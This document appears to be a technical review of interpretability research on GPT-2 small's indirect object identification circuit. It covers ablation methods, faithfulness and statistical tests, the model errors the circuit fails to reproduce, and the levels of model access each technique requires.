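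This also affects automated methods. Earlier researchers scored three circuit-finding algorithms against the zero-ablation answer, although the algorithms used or approximated resampling. All three seemed to miss parts of the circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of them to work on edges and scored all three against the resampling answer, and each recovered the circuit perfectly.

The IOI circuit's 87% score holds only for the version of the task defined by mean ablation over ABC prompts. *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes the less arbitrary standard of replacing a component's output with whichever constant does the least damage to the model's predictions. That would settle which value to insert, but not whether to cut nodes or edges, or which prompts to use.

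### A stricter test by one of the authors

Variengien, a member of the original team, later applied causal scrubbing to the circuit. He kept the correct input on the paths that the circuit includes and fed every other path a sentence from the same template with random names. He ran two versions on 100 samples:

| What the hypothesis allowed | Logit difference (mean ± standard deviation) | Share of the original |
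|---|---|---|
| Circuit heads, with all MLPs on every path | 1.85 ± 2.13 | 50% |
| Only direct links between heads inside the circuit, with wider freedom in how the inputs reach them | 0.83 ± 2.13 | 22% |

The first version is closer to the published claim, which treats the MLPs as black boxes. Variengien gives two reasons why its score is so far below 87%. Resampling does more damage here than averaging, and causal scrubbing selects paths, whereas the original test selected heads. In the original test, for example, the name movers could still receive the induction heads' correct output through routes outside the circuit.

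The large standard deviations measure the spread between prompts. With 100 samples, the uncertainty in the first mean is only about 0.2, so sampling error does not explain the drop to around half. If the values roughly follow a bell curve, the scrubbed model would give the wrong name a higher probability on about a fifth of the prompts, compared with 0.7% for the intact model.

Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than the faithfulness score had led him to think, though not bad enough to seriously undermine the original claims. His best guess was that the circuit is among the best small sets of paths for describing the behavior, but that many other paths also matter and are hard to describe briefly.

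### Statistical tests

A score of 50% or 87% is hard to judge without knowing what a poor circuit would get. To address this, Shi and colleagues ran formal hypothesis tests on six published circuits. Two came from Tracr models, where the correct circuit is known, and both passed every strict test that applied to them. The IOI circuit failed all three strict tests and passed two easier ones.

| Test | What a circuit must show | IOI circuit |
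|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | It outscores the full model on about half of the prompts | Failed (24%) |
| Independence | Without it, the rest of the model's scores are unrelated to the full model's | Failed (p = 0.01) |
| Minimality | Every connection matters more than most randomly added ones | Failed |
| Sufficiency | It is more faithful than random circuits | Passed |
| Partial necessity | Removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size | Passed |

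The equivalence test is severe because a circuit that scored 1% below the model on every prompt would fail it completely. Yet a circuit could pass with scores far above the model's on some prompts and far below on others. The IOI circuit outscored its model on 24% of inputs, which was better than the 3% to 10% for the other three circuits from trained models.

The 24% also illustrates Miller and colleagues' point. Their edge-level test gave a median recovery well above 100%, which implies that the circuit outscored the model on more than half of the prompts. Shi and colleagues also tested edges, but they used resampled values and a set-up that, according to Miller and colleagues, doesn't separate token positions. Both choices tend to lower the score.

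For the independence test, Shi and colleagues knocked out the circuit and compared the remaining model's score on each prompt with the full model's. The two sets of scores were still related, which they take to mean that the rest of the model retains information relevant to the task. This is plausible given the evidence for missing paths, but the relation could have a simpler cause. For instance, GPT-2 small might assign some names a higher probability than others in any sentence, which would affect both scores.

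Shi and colleagues' minimality test includes a baseline that the original test lacked. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new connections, and measured the change in score. They repeated this 10,000 times to estimate how much a presumably useless connection matters. Several connections in the IOI circuit mattered no more than that. When they removed connections starting with the least important, they could remove about 20% with little effect on faithfulness. This is consistent with the original result that every head matters, because a necessary head can have some unnecessary connections.

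On the sufficiency test, the circuit was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Shi and colleagues measured the gap between the circuit and the model on each prompt before averaging, so overshooting and undershooting couldn't cancel out. The comparison rules out luck, but it's a fairly weak standard because a random circuit of that size will almost always lack some connection needed for the task.

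In the necessity test, knocking out the IOI circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model, even though the model includes the circuit. This happened with resampled values but not with zero ablation. It may be because replacing everything with activations from unrelated names leaves no preference between "Mary" and "John", whereas replacing only the circuit leaves other parts that favor "John". Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from a knockout isn't enough to judge a circuit by.

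## What does the circuit leave unexplained?

GPT-2 small gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on slightly less than 1% of ordinary IOI prompts. These prompts barely affect an average over all prompts, so a circuit can get a good faithfulness score whatever it does on them. But if the circuit describes how the model chooses between the two names, it should also choose the wrong name on these prompts.

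Zhang and colleagues tested this on 100,000 prompts. The model preferred the subject's name on 884 of them. They ran the published 26-head circuit on all 884 and on a sample of 10,000 prompts that the model got right, and counted how often the circuit chose the same name as the model.

| Replacement for the heads outside the circuit | Agreement where the model is right | Agreement where the model is wrong |
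|---|---|---|
| Average over ABC prompts (mean ablation) | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Values from one ABC prompt (resampling) | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| The least damaging constants (optimal ablation) | about 100% | 10.0% |

There are only two possible answers, so when the circuit disagrees with the model on a prompt the model gets wrong, the circuit gives the right name. Under mean ablation, this happens on about 85% of the model's errors. The circuit and the model have similar error rates but mostly fail on different prompts. The percentages imply roughly 630 errors per 100,000 prompts for the circuit and 884 for the model, with only about 130 prompts that both get wrong.

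Resampling seems to give a better result, but the circuit then also fails on about 9% of the prompts that the model gets right. Its overall error rate is about ten times the model's, so it will share more of the model's errors partly by chance. Chance doesn't explain all of the shared errors, though, because the circuit still chooses the wrong name far more often on prompts that the model gets wrong than on those it gets right.

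The circuit agrees with the model less often on the model's errors than on its correct answers, and only part of this gap arises because the errors are close calls that any disturbance would reverse. Zhang and colleagues paired 805 of the errors with correct prompts on which the model's preference was about equally weak. Under mean ablation, the circuit agreed with the model on 94.9% of these correct prompts and 14.8% of the errors. Noise alone should have reversed both kinds about equally often, but the ablation mostly pushed the answer towards the right name. Under resampling, the matching reduced the gap from about 50 percentage points to 31, so close calls explain more of it there.

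Circuits from three automated methods have the same problem. Under mean ablation, they reproduced 11.4% to 41.7% of the model's errors, although these methods are designed to match the model's whole output and not just its correct answers. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in how one of the methods, ACDC, selects connections, error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct prompts fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

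### Restoring what the circuit left out

Zhang and colleagues then searched for additions to the published circuit that would reproduce more of the errors. There were 3,574 possible additions, each consisting of one head at one kind of position, such as head 0.3 at IO. The search rewarded agreement on errors, penalized both added size and any substantial loss of agreement elsewhere, and selected 63 additions.

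On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 model errors, the additions raised agreement on the errors from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on the other prompts fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. The larger circuit reproduced 137 more errors but lost 106 correct answers, a net gain of 31 prompts, so a measure of overall agreement would hardly have shown the difference.

Two comparisons suggest that the choice of additions mattered. Random additions with a matching structure reached between 17.3% and 41.3%, with a median of 29.3%. Shifting the published circuit's output towards the subject's name, by an amount that lowered agreement on correct prompts as much as the additions did, reached 20.4%. The additions also raised agreement under resampling, from 40.9% to 60.9% on errors and from 91.4% to 97.7% on correct prompts, so they aren't just compensating for a peculiarity of mean ablation.

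However, the extended circuit is much larger than the published one, with 89 pairs of a head and a position instead of 26, and it still misses a quarter of the errors. In a further check on 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct prompts fell by 0.85 points, more than the researchers' own limit of 0.5.

### Two omitted computations

Zhang and colleagues studied the 137 newly reproduced errors to find out how the additions work. One of their examples is "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", where the model prefers "Courtney".

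The object word, here "bone", is part of the explanation. The added heads pass on information about it, which changes what the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. The name movers then attend more to the subject and copy the wrong name. When the researchers inserted only this changed inhibition signal into the name movers' queries in the published circuit, the circuit chose the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts.

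They next replaced the information that the added heads retrieved from the object position with what those heads would have retrieved from "snack". The rest of the prompt and the heads' attention weights stayed the same. The replacement restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated it but held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. Most of the object's influence on these prompts therefore passes through the S-inhibition heads, but the experiment doesn't show which property of the object matters.

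Wang and colleagues had already suspected that objects affect the task, but through rival completions such as "a dog", which would compete with both names. The new result is that the object can also change which of the two names the model prefers.

The other omitted computation begins at the indirect object's name. Five heads in the first layer (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.10) write information there, and later MLPs transform it, changing the keys that the name movers compute for that name. The ordinary name movers then retrieve the right name less strongly, while the negative name movers retrieve it more strongly and lower its score. Inserting the changed keys only at the indirect object's position reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Inserting them only at the subject's two positions, or only at the remaining positions, reproduced none.

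Wang and colleagues left the name movers' keys out of their search. A head at "Mary" can't carry information about the later repetition of "John", but it can make "Mary" harder to retrieve, which can reverse the model's preference if it is already weak.

The 120 and the 35 add up to 155, which is 18 more than 137, so at least 18 of the errors can be reproduced by either change alone. The counts cover only errors that the additions had recovered, and the remaining 56 in the test set may have other causes. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the same two mechanisms operate in other circuits or tasks. They treat error reproduction as a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit.

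### Prompts that repeat both names

The circuit can also outperform the model on altered prompts. Wang and colleagues had shown that the model makes more mistakes when an added sentence repeats "Mary", but they tested only the full model. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ran the circuit on such prompts in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They added either one sentence ("Mary was happy") or two ("Mary was happy. Mary sat on a bench"), with 200 prompts of each kind. The table gives mean logit differences.

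| Occurrences of "Mary" | Full model | Published circuit | Circuit with extra connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | None needed |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The three-step procedure should fail when both names appear more than once. But on prompts with a third "Mary", the circuit's score barely changed and was about 2.6 times the model's.

The explanation lies in how researchers isolate a circuit. The published circuit includes the duplicate token and induction heads only at the second "John". In the full model, the same heads also respond to the second "Mary", but the knockout replaces their output there with an average from ABC prompts. The S-inhibition heads then receive a clear signal that "John" has occurred before and no such signal about "Mary", so the knockout in effect supplies the answer.

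Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking. It is a by-product of the knockout. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to the second "John".

Restoring the missing connections from the second "Mary" meant adding 10 to the circuit's 110, and a third "Mary" required another 10. Repeating the original path patching on these prompts found no new heads. The enlarged circuits recover 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference, so they are much closer to the model but still incomplete.

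Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. This is a fair description of its heads, but less so of the published circuit, which also specifies the positions where each head acts. It included too few positions for the new prompts.

The model still prefers the right name on average, perhaps partly because two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model. Both the model and the enlarged circuit do better when "Mary" comes first. Previous token head 2.2 tends to attend to whichever name appears first, and Nainani and colleagues suggest that it helps determine which repetition the model suppresses. Their evidence for this role is tentative because it comes largely from attention patterns.

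### Other variants, and what transfer can show

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tried a wider range of changes:

| Variant | Example | GPT-2 small's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | Mary, John, and Sam … John and Mary gave a drink to | 60.8% |
| Filler | … Mary was talking on the phone. John gave a drink to | 68.4% |
| Passive | Mary and John … John was given drink by | 94.8% |
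| Letters | Person X and Person Y … Person X gave a drink to Person | 99.8% |

The researchers tested circuits found by an automated method, not the published circuit. For each variant, the method selected the 5% of the model's connections with the highest importance scores, or about 1,600. The researchers then ran each circuit on another variant and counted it as transferring if it did about as well as the circuit found on that variant.

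In GPT-2 small, circuits transferred in only one direction for six of the seven pairs of variants compared, and in neither direction for the seventh, ordinary names and letters. The circuit found on names recovered 56% of the model's performance on letters, compared with 83% for the letter circuit. The letter circuit recovered 60% on names, compared with 73% for the name circuit. A slower method that ablates each connection directly gave the same pattern.

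However, the letter prompts differ from ordinary IOI prompts in more than the names. They end in "Person" instead of "to", and each earlier "Person" comes just before one of the letters. An induction head at the end of the prompt could therefore attend directly to the letters, which it couldn't do in an ordinary prompt. The model may well use a different mechanism for the letter prompts, but the new ending might be the reason.

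Even successful transfer would show only that a circuit's connections are enough for the other prompts, not that the model handles both variants in the same way. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by mixing IOI prompts with prompts from an unrelated task, in which the model continues a repeated sequence of names. A GPT-2 small circuit found on the sequences alone scored −0.47 on IOI, where 0 is the score with the whole model ablated and 1 is the full model's score. A circuit found on an equal mixture scored 0.63 on both tasks. A single circuit can therefore contain the parts needed for two mechanisms and score fairly well on each task.

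Failed transfer is also hard to interpret because the search for circuits is unreliable. Rai and colleagues accounted for random variation among the test prompts, but not for whether the search would have selected different connections from another set of prompts. The circuit found on BABA prompts scored 0.85 on passive sentences, while the circuit found on passive sentences scored only 0.52, so the search clearly missed a better circuit for passives. The passive circuit's failure on BABA prompts may therefore be due more to a poor circuit than to a different mechanism in the model.

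Researchers would have to examine what the heads do on each variant to show that the mechanisms differ. Neither Nainani and colleagues nor Rai and colleagues ran the published 26 heads on passive or three-person sentences, so their results don't show whether that circuit handles those sentences.

### Signals smaller than a head

Even on ordinary prompts, a list of heads may hide important differences. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt. Like Franco and Crovella, they looked at what earlier components write along the directions that a head's QK matrix reads. They removed the most influential of these signals until the head no longer attended strongly to its target, then traced the removed signals back through the model.

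Grouping GPT-2 small's circuits by similarity separated the prompts cleanly into ABBA and BABA, while the template made little difference. Many heads received similar signals in both groups, but the signals reaching name mover 9.9 at END had a negative cosine similarity between the groups, so they pointed in partly opposite directions.

An automated system used a language model to describe the signals. In the BABA prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at END, and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly". For ABBA prompts, where the right name comes first, the descriptions were vaguer and referred to parallel or repeated structures. This broadly fits Kissane and colleagues' finding that the model encodes which side of "and" a name is on. But only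 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had descriptions that passed a statistical check, and Franco and colleagues regard the descriptions as suggestive.

Franco and colleagues interpret the difference between the groups as evidence that the model has two mechanisms for finding the right name. The negative similarity alone is weak support for this, because a single position signal that takes opposite values for the two name orders would also make the inputs to head 9.9 point in opposite directions.

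### How patching a direction can mislead

There is good evidence that one direction in the residual stream carries much of the position signal. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found this direction with a form of activation patching that replaces an activation's component along one chosen direction with the component from another prompt and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

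The other prompt had the first two names in the opposite order. The researchers used optimization to search for the direction whose replacement did most to make the model prefer the wrong name. They searched at the END position in two places between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers: the residual stream after layer 8 and the internal values of the layer 8 MLP.

| What they replaced | Average fall in logit difference |
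|---|---|
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% |
| One direction inside the MLP | 46.7% |
| All of the MLP's internal values | −8% |

A fall of more than 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average. The MLP results are strange because replacing everything in the MLP slightly helped the model, while replacing one direction removed almost half of the logit difference.

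Makelov and colleagues explain how this can happen with a tiny network that outputs whatever number it receives. It has three hidden units. The first holds the input but has no connection to the output, the second is always 0, and the third holds the input and passes it on. The output is twice the second unit plus the third. Suppose the input is 3, and a researcher patches in values from a run with input 5, along a direction that combines the first two units equally:

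```
input 3:                         (3, 0, 3)    output = 2×0 + 3 = 3
input 5:                         (5, 0, 5)    output = 2×0 + 5 = 5
input 3, patched from input 5:   (4, 1, 3)    output = 2×1 + 3 = 5
```

The output becomes 5, as it would if the patch had changed the third unit, which carries the input, but that unit still holds 3. The patch instead created a new route to the output. The first unit differs between the two runs, and patching along the combined direction transferred half of that difference to the second unit, which never changes in normal operation.

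The same effect can occur in an MLP in GPT-2 small, which converts 3,072 internal values into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its internal values can't affect anything later. The direction found in the MLP lies partly in these dimensions. When Makelov and colleagues removed that part, which has no effect when patched alone, patching the rest lowered the logit difference by 13.5% instead of 46.7%. A comparable test on the residual stream direction reduced its effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. They also found a direction with an effect larger than 46.7% after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP learned.

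The MLP could in principle contain two real position signals that normally cancel out, and the patch could disturb one of them. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible, partly because they expect similar directions to exist in almost any MLP between two components that communicate.

A researcher who relied on the 46.7% alone, without comparing the direction with the whole component, might have added the layer 8 MLP to the circuit by mistake. Franco and colleagues' method avoids this particular mistake because it takes its directions from the weights of the head that receives the signal, so that head must be able to read them. This doesn't guarantee that the descriptions of the signals are correct.

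### What the sparse-feature audit adds

Sparse autoencoder features offer another way to look inside a component, and they also need testing. Moghadasi and Ghaderi recorded 24,576 features in the residual stream just before layer 8 and looked for those that were more active when GPT-2 small failed to produce the right name. The strongest such feature, which had an automatic label referring to cryptographic keys, was active on 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes.

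This suggested that the model mistakes "the keys" in the sentence for encryption keys, which then disrupts the task. Three checks counted against the idea:

- Removing the feature on the 45 prompts with "the keys" didn't help. The number of right answers went from three to two.
- A simple classifier predicted failures just as well from the 768 raw residual stream values (ROC-AUC 0.929) as from the 100 most relevant features (0.927).
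- The feature ranked first in only one of five random draws of prompts, although the model did badly on "the keys" in all five.

The effect of the object is therefore real, but the feature is probably just a marker for the word "keys". Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed one feature at one layer, so they can't rule out a cause in an earlier layer or one spread over several features.

They describe the model's 79.7% accuracy as in line with the original results, but that figure counts any first word other than the right name as a failure, while the original 99.3% compares only the two names. At the error rate that Zhang and colleagues found, GPT-2 small would rank the wrong name above the right one on only about 3 of 300 prompts. In most of the audit's 61 failures, therefore, the model probably ranked some other word above both names.

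If so, most of the audit's failures fall outside the behavior that the circuit is supposed to explain. But in the 884 errors that Zhang and colleagues studied, the model ranked the two names in the wrong order, so those errors do fall within what the circuit should explain.

### Four kinds of incompleteness

The gaps in the circuit are of four kinds, and each requires a different test:

| What is missing | Example | How to look for it |
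|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, which contribute to some wrong answers | Add heads back and compare individual answers, including errors |
| Inputs to known heads | The signal that "Mary" also occurs twice | Restore connections from other token positions |
| Detail within a head's input or output | The different signals that reach 9.9 in ABBA and BABA prompts | Separate the signals, then check each against the whole component |
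| Prompts | Passive sentences, or three people | Run the published circuit on them |

One failure can involve several of these. Of the five first-layer heads that change the name movers' keys, the circuit includes 0.1 and 0.10, but only at the second "John". Their effect at "Mary" is a missing input, and the other three heads are missing altogether. The large gaps that Wang and colleagues found with their greedy search could also come from missing heads or missing connections, and the size of a gap doesn't show which.

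Enlarging the circuit can fill in missing heads and inputs, but it doesn't help if the units are too coarse. A circuit with all 144 heads and every connection would reproduce all 884 errors, because it would be the model itself. Researchers would still have to work out what information the heads exchange and why that information sometimes leads to the wrong name.

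## Which techniques needed the model's weights or activations?

Anyone can download GPT-2 small's weights, so Wang and colleagues did not have to consider how much access each experiment required. For a private model, those requirements determine what an outsider can study. Many of the IOI experiments would have worked without the weights if the researchers could see and change the model's activations during a run.

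### Six levels of access

Writers on model access usually distinguish black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but they disagree about what "grey-box" means. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for access to some of the model's scores and activations and the ability to train it further. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to logs, prompts and other records of a deployed system, without the model's internals. A researcher with grey-box access might therefore be able to see where an attention head attends, but only under the first definition. Black-box access, which covers only inputs and outputs, is typical of current third-party evaluations, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

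The IOI work needs finer distinctions:

| Level | What the researcher can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Send text and receive text | See whether the model continues with "Mary" |
| Scores | Get the model's scores for chosen output tokens | Compare "Mary" with "John" at END |
| Reading activations | See values the model computes on a prompt | Check where head 9.9 attends |
| Overwriting activations | Replace those values and let the model continue | Give 9.9 its output from an ABC prompt |
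| Reading weights | Take individual matrices out of the model | Multiply the vector for "Mary" by 9.9's OV matrix |
| Gradients | Calculate how sensitive the output is to each internal value | Estimate the importance of every connection at once |

A higher level of access doesn't always include the lower ones. For example, a service could compute gradients for its users without showing them any weight matrices. But someone who downloads the weights and the code to run the model gets all six levels.

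### What each technique needs

The next table lists the minimum access each technique needs in its usual form. Techniques that overwrite activations also need scores to measure the result.

| Technique | Least access | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompts that repeat "Mary" | Text | The wrong name can appear in the output; measuring the margin takes scores |
| Logit difference, and finding the model's 884 errors | Scores | "John" needs a score even when the model would never output it |
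| Attention patterns, on IOI prompts or random tokens | Reading activations | The model computes them afresh for each prompt |
| Training a sparse autoencoder, or predicting failures from activations | Reading activations | Both learn from recorded values; removing a feature takes overwriting |
| Zero, mean and resample ablation | Overwriting activations | The rest of the model has to respond to the replacement |
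| Faithfulness, completeness and minimality tests | Overwriting activations | They are ablations of many heads at once |
| Activation patching, including the test of position and token signals | Overwriting activations | Values from one prompt go into a run on another |
| Path patching and causal scrubbing | Overwriting activations | They replace what one component receives and hold others fixed |
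| Conditional co-ablation and the dose experiments | Overwriting activations | They remove or weaken the name movers, then measure other heads |
| ACDC, an automated circuit search | Overwriting activations | It removes one connection at a time and compares the scores of all tokens |
| Correlation between a head's attention and its output | Reading weights | The name's output vector comes from the matrix that produces logits |
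| Copy scores, and the QK and OV analysis of copy suppression | Reading weights | They test a matrix on tokens the head may not attend to in any prompt |
| Splitting a QK matrix into simpler pieces | Reading weights | The pieces come from the matrix itself |
| Attribution-based circuit search and Edge Pruning | Gradients | They score or adjust all connections together |
| Optimal ablation, and the search for the position direction | Gradients | An optimizer has to find the best values |
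| The error study's search for missing heads | Gradients | They shorten a list of 3,574 candidates |

A researcher can compute the logit difference from the two names' output probabilities, without the raw logits. Softmax divides the exponentials of both names' logits by the same total, so the difference between their log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. If "Mary" has a probability of 49% and "John" has 1.4%, the ratio is 35 and the logit difference is ln 35, or about 3.56.

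Path patching needs more detailed control than the table shows, because the researcher has to hold individual heads fixed while changing the query, key or value input of one later head. An interface that exposed only the residual stream between layers wouldn't be enough, because the outputs of a layer's 12 heads and its MLP are already added together there.

Overwriting activations can also replace reading weights. A head's OV matrix is a linear map, so a researcher who can insert any vector and read the result can recover the whole matrix from 768 linearly independent vectors, one for each dimension of the residual stream. The copy score therefore doesn't require the weights if the interface gives enough access, though having them makes the calculation much easier.

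### What weights and gradients add

Weights let a researcher study a head without choosing prompts first. McDougall and colleagues used the weights to test copy suppression in head 10.7 across GPT-2 small's whole vocabulary. Their table of which token suppresses which covers every pair of about 50,000 tokens, or 2.5 billion entries, which would have been impractical to test in real sentences.

A calculation from weights describes an idealised head that attends to only one token. McDougall and colleagues therefore also examined cases in ordinary web text where the head attended strongly to an earlier token. In 78% of these cases, that token was among the ten whose scores the head lowered most, close to the 85% of tokens that passed the same test in the calculation from weights. Their analysis of what the head attends to fits its real behavior less closely, which they list as a limitation.

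Gradients mainly save computing. A gradient gives the rate at which the output changes when an internal value changes slightly, and one backward pass through the model calculates it for every activation. Edge attribution patching, the usual attribution-based search, uses these rates to estimate what patching each connection would do:

```
estimated effect = (altered activation − original activation) · gradient
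```

In its simplest form, this method takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many connections the researcher scores. Zhang and colleagues' version averages the gradient over five steps between the two inputs, so it takes several times more computation. The estimate is exact only if the output responds linearly, so researchers often follow it with real ablations.

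Zhang and colleagues did this when they looked for the heads missing from the published circuit. They gave each of the 3,574 candidates a gate g:

```
output used = average output + g × (real output − average output)
```

A gate of 0 ablates the candidate and a gate of 1 restores it. The gradient with respect to each gate estimates how much restoring that candidate would help. Each step of the search used gradients to rank the candidates, then fully tested at most 13 combinations of the best ones on 42,584 prompts, which took up to about 550,000 forward passes. Testing all 3,574 candidates individually would have taken 152 million forward passes per step. Because the final tests only overwrite activations, the search could have been done without gradients, but it would have taken much longer.

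### Running the experiments through a service

Researchers can do everything in the table with downloaded weights. They could also have done most of the original search, including every ablation and path-patching experiment, through a service that let them read and overwrite activations on someone else's computer.

Such services already exist for open models. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe NNsight, a software library, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a computing service. They built the service because downloadable weights are of limited use to researchers who can't run the model. Loading a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of GPU memory, while GPT-2 small needs about half a gigabyte. In their survey of 184 interpretability papers, 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below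 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%, although much stronger open models were available by then.

An experiment runs in five steps:

1. The researcher writes ordinary Python code that refers to parts of the model, such as the output of layer 5.
2. NNsight records the operations without carrying them out. The record, called an intervention graph, lists which values to take from the model, what to calculate from them and where to put the results.
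3. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, which keeps the model loaded.
4. NDIF runs the model and makes the changes at the points listed.
5. NDIF returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

A change can't depend on something the model computes later in the same run, so path patching still takes several runs. But a researcher can send them as one session, and activations from one run are then available in the next without leaving the server. The server can also compute the logit difference and send back only that number. Doing this work on the server saves time. NDIF was much faster at activation patching than Petals, an older system that sends the internal values to the researcher's computer and back.

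For their speed tests, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues patched activations on a batch of 32 IOI prompts. They used Meta's OPT models, the smallest of which is about the size of GPT-2 small:

| Model | Where it ran | Setting up the model | Patching 32 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million parameters | Researcher's own GPU node | 0.64 s | 0.021 s |
| OPT, 125 million parameters | NDIF | 0.15 s | 0.541 s |
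| OPT, 66 billion parameters | Researcher's own GPU node | 23.7 s | 1.89 s |
| OPT, 66 billion parameters | NDIF | 0.42 s | 2.74 s |

For the small model, communication adds about half a second to each request, which makes patching roughly 26 times slower. The delay matters much less for the large model, and the researcher doesn't have to own the hardware.

NDIF hosts models whose weights are already public, such as Meta's Llama-3.1-405B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, according to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. It doesn't provide access to closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. If downloading a model requires the provider's permission, users need that permission to use it through NDIF too. In a test with up to 100 simultaneous users, the typical waiting time rose roughly in line with the number of users. The service is free, but it's not entirely clear who may use it. According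 to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the publicly funded computing is limited to people with a US affiliation or collaborator, but NDIF elsewhere describes all the hosted models as open for public use.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that developers of closed models could offer the same kind of access while keeping their parameters secret. This is technically feasible, but the developer would have to restrict what users can read. Users who could insert any vector and see the results could reconstruct the model's linear layers, just as they could reconstruct a head's OV matrix. A service that returned only logit differences would reveal far less and still support path patching. However, it would not provide the attention patterns and copy scores that the team needed to work out what the heads did.

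### The cost of one sweep

In one sweep of path patching, a researcher fixes a receiver and tries every head as the sender. For each pair of prompts, the runs that record the original and ABC activations serve all the senders. Each sender then needs two more runs, one to find what the receiver would get and one to measure the effect. With 144 heads and 200 pairs:

```
200 × (2 + 2 × 144) = 58,000 forward passes
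```

This is an upper limit. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the last run only has to convert that stream into logits, so about 29,200 full passes are enough. If the receivers are the name movers' queries, only the 120 heads in layers 0 to 9 can affect them, so the total falls to 48,400.

At 32 prompts per batch, 58,000 passes make about 1,800 batches. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured 0.021 seconds per batch for the small OPT model. At that speed, a sweep would take around 40 seconds on a high-end GPU. Wang and colleagues describe at least eight sweeps: two to the logits (before and after removing the name movers), one to the name movers' queries, three to the inputs of the S-inhibition heads, and two to the inputs of the induction heads. All eight would take about five minutes. These are rough estimates, since path patching does more work per batch than the benchmark,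 but the computing was clearly a small part of the project.

Having GPT-2 small on their own machine also made it easier for the researchers to fix mistakes. They first averaged over the wrong reference prompts and had to change their ablations, but repeating the experiments required little beyond their time.

The same sweep would take more time or money through an interface that charges for or limits each request. If every pass were a separate request and took the half second measured for NDIF, one sweep would take almost nine hours and eight would take about three days. Batching the prompts, if the interface allowed it, would cut a sweep to around 16 minutes. The 58,000 prompts, at about 15 tokens each, total less than a million tokens, so a price per token might be affordable, but a price or limit on each request would make the sweep impractical.

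Path patching also takes more compute on larger models. A sweep of a model with 1,000 heads would need about 400,000 passes, and each pass would itself take more compute. At that size, researchers would probably use gradients to choose a few promising heads and use path patching only on those. For 200 pairs of prompts, the simplest gradient method takes 400 forward passes and 200 backward passes, whether the model has 144 heads or 1,000.

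### What text alone could have shown

Someone could have discovered that GPT-2 small relies on repeated names just by sending it sentences and reading its continuations, without knowing anything about attention heads. Adding a sentence that repeats "Mary" makes the model prefer the wrong name more often, but still on a minority of prompts. This result fits neither the rule based on counting names nor the rule based on finding the subject.

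Wang and colleagues measured this effect from the model's scores. Generated text gives a less direct measure, because the model may continue with neither name. An outsider can still estimate the logit difference by repeating the prompt many times, though this is slow and requires an interface that samples each word from the model's unaltered probabilities. With the probabilities used earlier, 49% and 1.4%, 1,000 samples would give about 490 continuations with "Mary" and 14 with "John". The estimated logit difference would then be 3.56, with a standard error of about 0.27.

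Some of the model's failures, such as the one after "gave the keys to", are also visible in its output text, but looking for their causes inside the model requires access to its activations.

Someone working only from the model's text inputs and outputs would probably not have found the position signal, because no wording of an ordinary IOI sentence can make it conflict with the token signal. The backup name movers would be just as hard to detect, since the evidence for them is that the model keeps working after researchers remove the name movers. An outsider would also have no reason to suspect that two heads were lowering the score of the right answer.

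### What closed models permit

Researchers who study today's closed models often have only text to work with. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) sets out what researchers can conclude from that text. It defines a closed model as a system that accepts text, processes it in a hidden way and returns text. An open-weight model comes with its weights, its tokenizer and enough code to run it.

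| Research goal | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that some system can do a task | Enough | Enough |
| Producing answers that people can check | Enough | Enough |
| Measuring a model's performance, or comparing models | Only in principle | Enough |
| Explaining a model from its behavior | Only in principle | Enough |
| Explaining a model from its internal mechanisms | Not enough | Sometimes enough |

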